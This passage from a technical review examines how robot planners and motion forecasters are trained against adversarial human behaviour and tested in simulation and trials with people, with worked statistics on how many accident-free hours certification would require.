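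This guarantee applies only when the planner knows in advance how the other person will move. In the game, the planner receives that movement before choosing its own and is then scored against it. A robot has only a forecast, so if the forecast shows a cyclist swerving left and the cyclist swerves right, the guarantee doesn't apply.

The order of moves matters for the same reason. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025), which treats a person as a robot's opponent but doesn't train a forecaster, distinguishes two versions of such a game. In one, the person commits to a movement and the robot responds. In the other, the robot commits first and the person responds in the most harmful way. Suppose a robot's arm and a person's hand can each go left or right, and collide if they go to the same side. The robot can always avoid a collision if it moves second, but a hostile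 person can always hit the arm if the robot moves first. Kedia and colleagues' game is the first version, which is easier for the robot. A lunge at a bench is closer to the second, because the arm is already moving when the lunge begins.

The comparison with the demonstrator can also be too generous to the planner. Two people who meet in a corridor usually step to opposite sides, so the recordings contain few collisions. The game pairs the demonstrator's step with a newly drawn forecast of the other person. If both are equally likely to step either way and the draws are independent, they collide half the time. The demonstrator then appears to collide much more often than they did, so the planner can match them without planning well.

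The game's cost function is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in the forecaster's probabilities and linear in the planner's. In such games, if both players use *no-regret* strategies, the average of their play over all rounds is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. A no-regret strategy is one that, in the long run, does about as well per round as the best single choice in hindsight.

The last round of training may not be near the equilibrium, even in a simple bilinear game. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to make $xy$ small and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The equilibrium is at $x=y=0$. If the players start from $x=1$ and $y=0$ and both take gradient steps of 0.1 at the same time, $(x, y)$ spirals away from the equilibrium. After 100 rounds it is 1.64 away, compared with 1 at the start, while the average of the rounds is 0.26 away. Kedia and colleagues' algorithm keeps the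 networks from the last round.

A neural network's probabilities also depend highly nonlinearly on its weights, so the game over weights is no longer bilinear. *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (2024) cites examples of such games in which the last round doesn't converge and even the average over rounds doesn't settle at a point with zero slope. *STay-ON-the-Ridge* (2022) states that essentially no earlier algorithm could guarantee reaching a local equilibrium in general games of this kind, and proposes one that does. Kedia and colleagues used ordinary gradient steps. The likelihood term may steady their training by pulling the forecaster back towards the recordings, but the evidence for their planner comes from the tests, not the theorem.

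### Biasing forecasts without a game

In *RAP*, Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues (2022) train a forecaster without having two networks compete. It learns to overstate the probability of high-cost futures, so that the average cost under this biased forecast equals a measure of risk. The robot then needs fewer samples to notice a rare danger. If the biased forecast raises a lunge's probability from 1 per cent to 20, the chance that ten samples all miss it falls from 90 per cent to about 11. They tested the method in a simple simulation and on one real dataset.

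*Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025) biases the forecasts while the car is driving, by steering a diffusion model towards behaviour that would harm a specific candidate plan. It also keeps normal predictions, because a planner that considers only adversarial ones becomes too cautious. Kedia and colleagues' planner may have this problem, since it receives a single adversarial forecast.

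### From walking and driving to work at a bench

All the evidence for the two games comes from synthetic series, simulated driving, and simulated or recorded walking. Kedia and colleagues' ETH-UCY results rely on recordings of people, who can't react to the plan. *CriticalScenes* (2026) points out the same weakness in tests of driving software. Kedia and colleagues leave tests with people who suddenly change their goals for future work.

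Newer work tests planners in scenes that respond to them, but mostly for cars. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) trains a planner in a simulator where learned adversaries control one or two other road users. In the examples shown, the trained planner reacts earlier than the original and avoids the original's collisions or near-collisions. The adversaries hardly change how well the car follows traffic rules, which suggests that they make driving harder without disrupting the rest of the scene.

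Nobody seems to have published either game for a person's whole body next to a robot arm. Recent forecasters for assembly work learn from recordings without an adversary. Falqueto and colleagues plan to let a planner weigh several predicted gestures by their probabilities, which would help with uncertain intentions but wouldn't search for the most harmful gesture.

Extending this training from pedestrians to workers is a large step, because a path in ETH-UCY consists of 12 positions on the ground, or 24 numbers, while a one-second forecast of a body has 1,650. An adversary with that much freedom could lengthen a forearm or bend an elbow backwards to reach the robot arm, so the training would need penalties for impossible bodies, like those in the attacks on poses. The recordings would also need more frequent samples. ETH-UCY has one position every 0.4 seconds, and the arm in the bench example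 stops in 0.3, so a hand could lunge into its path and the arm could stop between two data points.

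## Testing robots against unusual human behaviour

The easiest way to test a finished robot is to replay recordings of people and check what the robot would have done beside them. Kedia and colleagues evaluated ManiCast this way. They also ran the whole system with two new people who could react to the arm, but judged those runs only qualitatively.

A recorded person can't react to the robot. Suppose the arm swings in front of a worker who is reaching for a screw. A real worker would probably pause or pull back, but the recorded hand keeps moving through the arm, so the test counts a collision that might never have happened. The test can also miss a hazard, which is more dangerous. If the swing would startle a real worker into knocking over a tray and grabbing at it, the recording still shows somebody calmly driving screws, so the robot passes.

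*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) describes two errors that come from testing robots with recordings. These tests understate how serious a robot's mistakes are, because they never reach the situations those mistakes lead to. They also misjudge a robot's value when people respond to it by taking on new goals. Even a simple handover is hard to simulate from recordings, because the person has to wait for the robot. *Human-Robot Gym* solves this by marking a waiting phase in each recording and playing that phase forwards and backwards at irregular speeds, so that the simulated person fidgets until the object arrives.

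Recordings also lack rare behaviour. If a worker grabs at a falling part once in 100 hours, a two-hour collection such as CHICO has a 2 per cent chance of recording one.

Forecasting models that score better on recorded movement don't always make a robot behave better. In the driving tests in *Closing the Loop*, some forecasting networks with up to 86 per cent fewer parameters than the full-sized versions led to equally good or better driving. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (2023) reports that a neural network with promising accuracy on recorded pedestrians did worse in simulated navigation than a forecast that assumed constant velocity.

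### Simulated people who act during the test

In a *closed-loop* test, the robot's actions change what happens next. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tests robot arms this way on 37 tabletop tasks in which an animated person hands over objects, does part of the job, picks up something the robot needs or works nearby. Some of the person's actions start when the gripper gets close to an object. Each controller attempted every task 100 times, and any collision with the person counted as a failure.

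| Controller | Tasks completed | Attempts with a collision | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that knows what the person is doing | 99% | 0.0% | 15.8 cm |
| Same program without that knowledge | 48% | 29.9% | 12.6 cm |
| π0, a large pretrained network | 19% | 20.7% | 9.5 cm |
| ACT, trained by imitation | 10% | 10.2% | 13.3 cm |
| Diffusion Policy, trained by imitation | 9% | 17.4% | 12.0 cm |
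| SmolVLA, a small pretrained network | 6% | 21.4% | 10.4 cm |

*Results in simulation, from Zhou and colleagues.*

Of the four learned controllers, π0 completed the most tasks, but it hit the person twice as often as ACT did. ACT may have collided less partly because it got less done near the person. The first two rows provide the strongest evidence here that it helps to know what a person will do, although the program received perfect information, which no forecaster can supply.

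The simulated people follow scripts and don't adapt to the robot as real people would. Zhou and colleagues warn that safety in simulation is not evidence of safe deployment, and *HRIBench* (2026), another simulated test of robots working with people, gives a similar warning.

The designer also has to think of each script. In *Robust Motion Planning and Safety Benchmarking in Human Workspaces*, Lo, Alkoby and Stone tested a mobile robot's planner against several kinds of simulated pedestrian, modelled on how people had responded to a real robot. The planner assumed the worst only at moments that could decide whether a collision happened. It had no collisions, even though its model of the pedestrian was often wrong. This is encouraging for those kinds of pedestrian, but it is little evidence about kinds that nobody thought to include.

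### Searching for plausible people who make a robot fail

A program can search for the dangerous behaviour instead. In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, He, Erickson and colleagues (2023) trained simulated people to make a robot fail while moving like real people. This search only tests the robot and doesn't change its control policy, whereas the adversarial forecasters described earlier help to train a planner.

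If the search could use any movement, it would find failures easily, but many would involve things no person does. If it had to stay very close to ordinary movement, it might find none. He and colleagues therefore vary how human-like the movement must be. For a robot $\pi_R$ and a reference person $\pi_H$, they look for the simulated person

$$\tilde\pi_H=\arg\max_{\pi'_H}\bigl[-R(\pi_R,\pi'_H)-\lambda\,D(\pi'_H\,\|\,\pi_H)\bigr]$$

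where $R$ is the robot's reward for the task and $D$ measures how far the new person's behaviour is from the reference person's. With $\lambda=0$, the result is a saboteur. With a very large $\lambda$, it is the reference person again.

A second network, the *discriminator*, is trained to distinguish the two kinds of behaviour and is used to compute the distance $D$. The *naturalness* of a simulated person is the share of their behaviour that the discriminator wrongly classifies as the reference person's. The failure score is the robot's total penalty on the task, rescaled so that 200 becomes 0 and 1,400 becomes 1.

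Each value of $\lambda$ gives one simulated person, plotted as a point on a chart of naturalness against failure. The *natural-adversarial frontier* joins the points for which the search found nobody both more natural and worse for the robot. The search method, RIGID, starts with widely spaced values of $\lambda$ and adds more where naturalness changes most. Computing one frontier took 54 training runs and 648 hours of processor time.

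### Reading the frontier

Suppose the search gives these frontiers for two robot arms, one grey and one blue:

| Naturalness | Failure score, grey arm | Failure score, blue arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the frontier of 0.58 for the grey arm and about 0.46 for the blue one. He et al. use this area as a single measure of robustness, where lower is better, so the blue arm is more robust by this measure. But at a naturalness of 0.8, the blue arm's failure score is twice the grey arm's. If users will move much like the reference person, the grey arm is the better choice. He et al. advise looking at the whole curve, because a few simulated people may cause dangerous failures even when the area is small.

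Real people can be placed on the same chart. If someone with a naturalness of 0.4 gives the grey arm a failure score of 0.5, they are below the arm's frontier, so the search has already found equally natural behaviour that causes a worse failure. A score of 0.9 at the same naturalness would be above the frontier and show that the search had missed a worse case.

### The itch-scratching tests

He and colleagues tested the method on one simulated task, in which a robot arm mounted on a seat scratches an itch on a seated person's forearm or upper arm. Only the person knows where the itch is. The robot's reward falls if its hand is far from the person or touches the wrong place. A high failure score can therefore mean that the arm hit the person dangerously or only that it stayed away.

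The robots succeeded almost every time with the simulated person they had trained with. The search then found many failures with people whose naturalness was between 0.4 and 0.8, including some in which the arm hit the person's head.

Eight newcomers used the robots in virtual reality after watching three typical runs, which they were asked to imitate in their own way. One of the researchers then acted as an expert trying to make the robots collide. The behaviour of all nine people fell below the frontier for both robots. The expert found the robot with the larger area under its frontier easier to break, because extending an arm sent it into an unstable spin. In a separate test, 15 newcomers compared behaviour from the search with virtual-reality behaviour that had a similar naturalness score, and saw little difference in how close each was to the typical runs.

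This is fairly good evidence that the search finds failures more efficiently than a person does. It is weaker evidence for He and colleagues' suggestion that the frontier encloses every failure. Eight people who have just been asked to imitate typical runs are unlikely to do anything rare, and nobody in virtual reality can be hurt. The appendix also contains a counterexample, in which replacing the discriminator with a different measure of naturalness led the search to some failures it had missed before. Like the attacks on forecasters, the search shows only that a robot can fail at least this badly.

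They also compared ways of making the robot sturdier:

| Training | Area under the frontier | Success with the usual person |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated person | 0.630 | 100% |
| Three simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, which learns to recognise kinds of behaviour | 0.668 | 95% |
| Extra training on failures from the search | 0.473 | 100% |

*From He and colleagues. A smaller area means a sturdier robot.*

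He and colleagues claim that the existing methods improved robustness, but PALM's area is larger than that of ordinary training. They acknowledge that the frontier varies at random from one search to the next, so differences of a few hundredths may mean little. Extra training on the failures gave a much larger improvement, but a person selected those failures, and the same search that produced them also scored the result.

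### What the naturalness score leaves out

The score measures how closely a movement resembles the reference data, which in these tests was about ten minutes of behaviour by a simulated person. The simulated person had learned to move by trial and error alongside a robot. A real patient with a tremor might therefore get a low score for movements they make every day. He et al. propose using recordings of real people, but a lunge missing from the recordings would still be scored as unnatural.

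The discriminator also judges each moment separately, so it can reject a strange pose but may accept ordinary poses in a strange order, such as an arm reaching out and withdrawing several times in a second. He and colleagues chose this design because a discriminator with memory would make training harder.

An engineer can use the frontier to find failures worth fixing and to compare robots, but can't calculate accidents per hour from it, because naturalness is not a probability. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that people behave this way half the time, or even once a year.

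### An arm beside somebody who ignores it

Trials with real people avoid the problem of simulated behaviour. In *Experimental Evaluation of Human Motion Prediction*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2020) compared four prediction methods on an industrial arm, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD/7L. The arm fetched computer parts while a person reached into its workspace. One Kinect depth camera tracked the person's right wrist about 20 times a second. Each method used the last three wrist positions to predict the next three, about 0.15 seconds ahead.

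Two of the forecasters were linear and two were small neural networks. One of each kind stayed fixed after training, and the other kept adapting to the person. After every new wrist position, the adapting network corrected the weights $\theta$ in its last layer:

$$\hat\theta_{k+1}=\hat\theta_k+F_k\Phi_k^{\top}\tilde x_{k+1}$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the latest forecast error, $\Phi$ contains the features the network computed from the movement, and $F$ sets the size of the correction. If the wrist keeps ending up to the left of the forecast, later forecasts shift left. Each observation gradually loses weight, falling to half after about 17 seconds with the published setting.

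Zhao and colleagues had the person make four set movements, 20 times each, with every forecaster and again with no forecast. They asked the person to ignore the robot as long as the emergency brakes kept the person safe, and called this a worst case.

| Forecaster | Average forecast error | Average distance from the arm | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.5 cm | 0.66 |
| Linear, fixed | 46.8 cm | 92.1 cm | 0.35 |
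| Linear, adapting | 14.5 cm | 55.8 cm | 0.57 |
| Neural network, fixed | 23.0 cm | 54.9 cm | 0.40 |
| Neural network, adapting | 12.1 cm | 56.0 cm | 0.55 |

*Averages over 80 trials each, from Zhao and colleagues. An efficiency of 1 means that the arm stayed as close to its target as it does with nobody there.*

Forecasts at least doubled the distance between the person and the arm. Adaptation didn't increase this distance, but it made the arm more efficient. For the neural network, efficiency rose from 0.40 to 0.55.

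The arm was most efficient without any forecast, although Zhao and colleagues also conclude that forecasts improved efficiency. Even the adapting forecasters lowered efficiency by 13 to 17 per cent. The results support a narrower claim, that a forecast keeps the arm farther from the person but makes it less efficient, and that the loss is smaller when the forecast adapts.

The arm stayed furthest from the person, at 92 centimetres, when it used the least accurate forecaster. The forecasts were probably so wrong that the arm avoided places where the person wasn't. This forecaster would be the safest of the four by distance alone, but distance is an incomplete measure of safety because an arm that never moved would also score well.

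The distance is also an average over the whole trial. If the arm is 60 centimetres away for nine tenths of the time and 2 centimetres away for the rest, the average is 54 centimetres, about the same as in the table. The closest approach in each trial would be more useful, but the paper doesn't report it, nor does it give the number of collisions or participants. The forecasters received a label for the current movement and had trained on 30 examples of each movement, so the trial covers people who ignore the robot but not people who do something unexpected.

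### Newer trials with people

In later trials, people often didn't behave as the robot's designers had assumed. Stratton and colleagues ran navigation trials with two robots at sites in different parts of the world. Many people didn't make room for a robot that had made room for them, and the robot's performance suffered. When the robot moved more efficiently, people often moved less efficiently and felt less comfortable.

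People's behaviour also changes as they get used to a robot. *AToM* (2025) describes a trial in which ten people each met a wheeled robot at a doorway 20 times. One of them always went first after the fifth round. Another went first in rounds 6 to 11 but gave way after round 15. A test with only five rounds per person would have missed both patterns. The robot updates its model of each person as they interact, and it moved more efficiently once their behaviour settled. No round ended in a collision.

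*Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a review of pedestrian forecasting, says that people's reactions depend on the robot's body and behaviour. Results with a small wheeled robot may therefore not apply to an industrial arm.

A few trials deliberately include people who behave aggressively or get in the robot's way. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* includes ten trials of each forecaster with an aggressive walker. Zhou and colleagues tested a real robot arm on emptying a bin while a person helped or got in the way. Training on simulated people raised the arm's success rate from 13 to 33 per cent when the person helped, but when the person held or inspected the object it needed, the arm failed all 30 trials with or without that training. The team didn't measure the arm's distance from the person precisely enough to assess safety.

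### Hours without an accident

Trials like these can reveal common problems, but they are far too short to show that serious accidents are rare. Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate of $r$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$. The highest rate that is still consistent with an accident-free trial at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

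$$e^{-rT}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

After 100 hours without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100 hours. Showing that the rate is below one in a million hours, the upper end of performance level d, takes about 3 million hours without an accident. The company with 500 robots from the earlier example would need three years to collect them. If one accident happened along the way, the company would need about 4.7 million hours in total.

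The same rule applies to trials counted in rounds. The 200 doorway rounds without a collision show that the collision rate is below about 1.5 per cent per round. At that limit, someone who used the doorway 50 times a day could still be hit on most days. The limit also assumes that the rounds are independent, but each person made 20 of them. If each person's rounds all went the same way, the trial would amount to ten observations, and the limit would be 26 per cent.

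The conditions during the 3 million hours also have to resemble those the robot will work in afterwards. New software, a different gripper or a new kind of task may change the rate, and strictly speaking the count of hours then starts again.

Engineers can shorten the test by staging the dangerous moments. If a worker lunges towards the arm once in 100 hours, and the goal is less than one accident from lunges in a million hours, the arm can hit the worker in at most one lunge in 10,000. Showing this takes 30,000 staged lunges without a hit. With a mechanical hand and one lunge every 30 seconds, that is 250 hours of testing. But the calculation is only valid if engineers know how often people lunge, for which there is hardly any data, and if the mechanical hand moves like a person's. The simulated placements of Thumm and colleagues shorten the test in a similar way and rely on similar assumptions.

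### Commercial claims of predictive safety

Companies already sell safety systems that they describe as predictive. On 2 January 2026, Algorized (2026) and the robot maker KUKA announced what they called the industry's first Predictive Safety Engine, and planned to show it on a KUKA arm at the CES trade fair. It uses radar instead of cameras to tell people from objects, detect breathing and predict whether somebody is about to hand something over, walk through or get into danger. The robot then adjusts its speed without stopping.

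The announcement gives no failure rate, number of trials or description of a test. The safety certificate it mentions, SIL 2, covers the same range of failure rates as performance level d, but it belongs to the Texas Instruments radar sensor. A sensor can work perfectly while the software misjudges what the person will do next. In February, Algorized announced deployments with large car makers and industrial companies and 13 million dollars in new funding, again without giving a failure rate. The companies may have shown such figures to customers or certifiers, but outsiders can't check the claim.

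NVIDIA supports the case for Halos, its safety platform for robots, by citing its experience with cars and the certificates and outside assessments of its hardware, software and development processes. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building Halos into a system that detects people. Detecting people is easier to certify than predicting their movement, because an engineer can check whether somebody was there.

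Some robot makers publish failure rates for ordinary safety functions. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* gives a rate below $1.8\times10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour for each function. A customer who connects an outside device has to add up the rates of all the parts. With the camera system of Thumm and colleagues, which has a bound of $9.5\times10^{-7}$, the total could be as high as $1.13\times10^{-6}$, just outside level d. The total can't be calculated for a predictive system whose failure rate is unknown.
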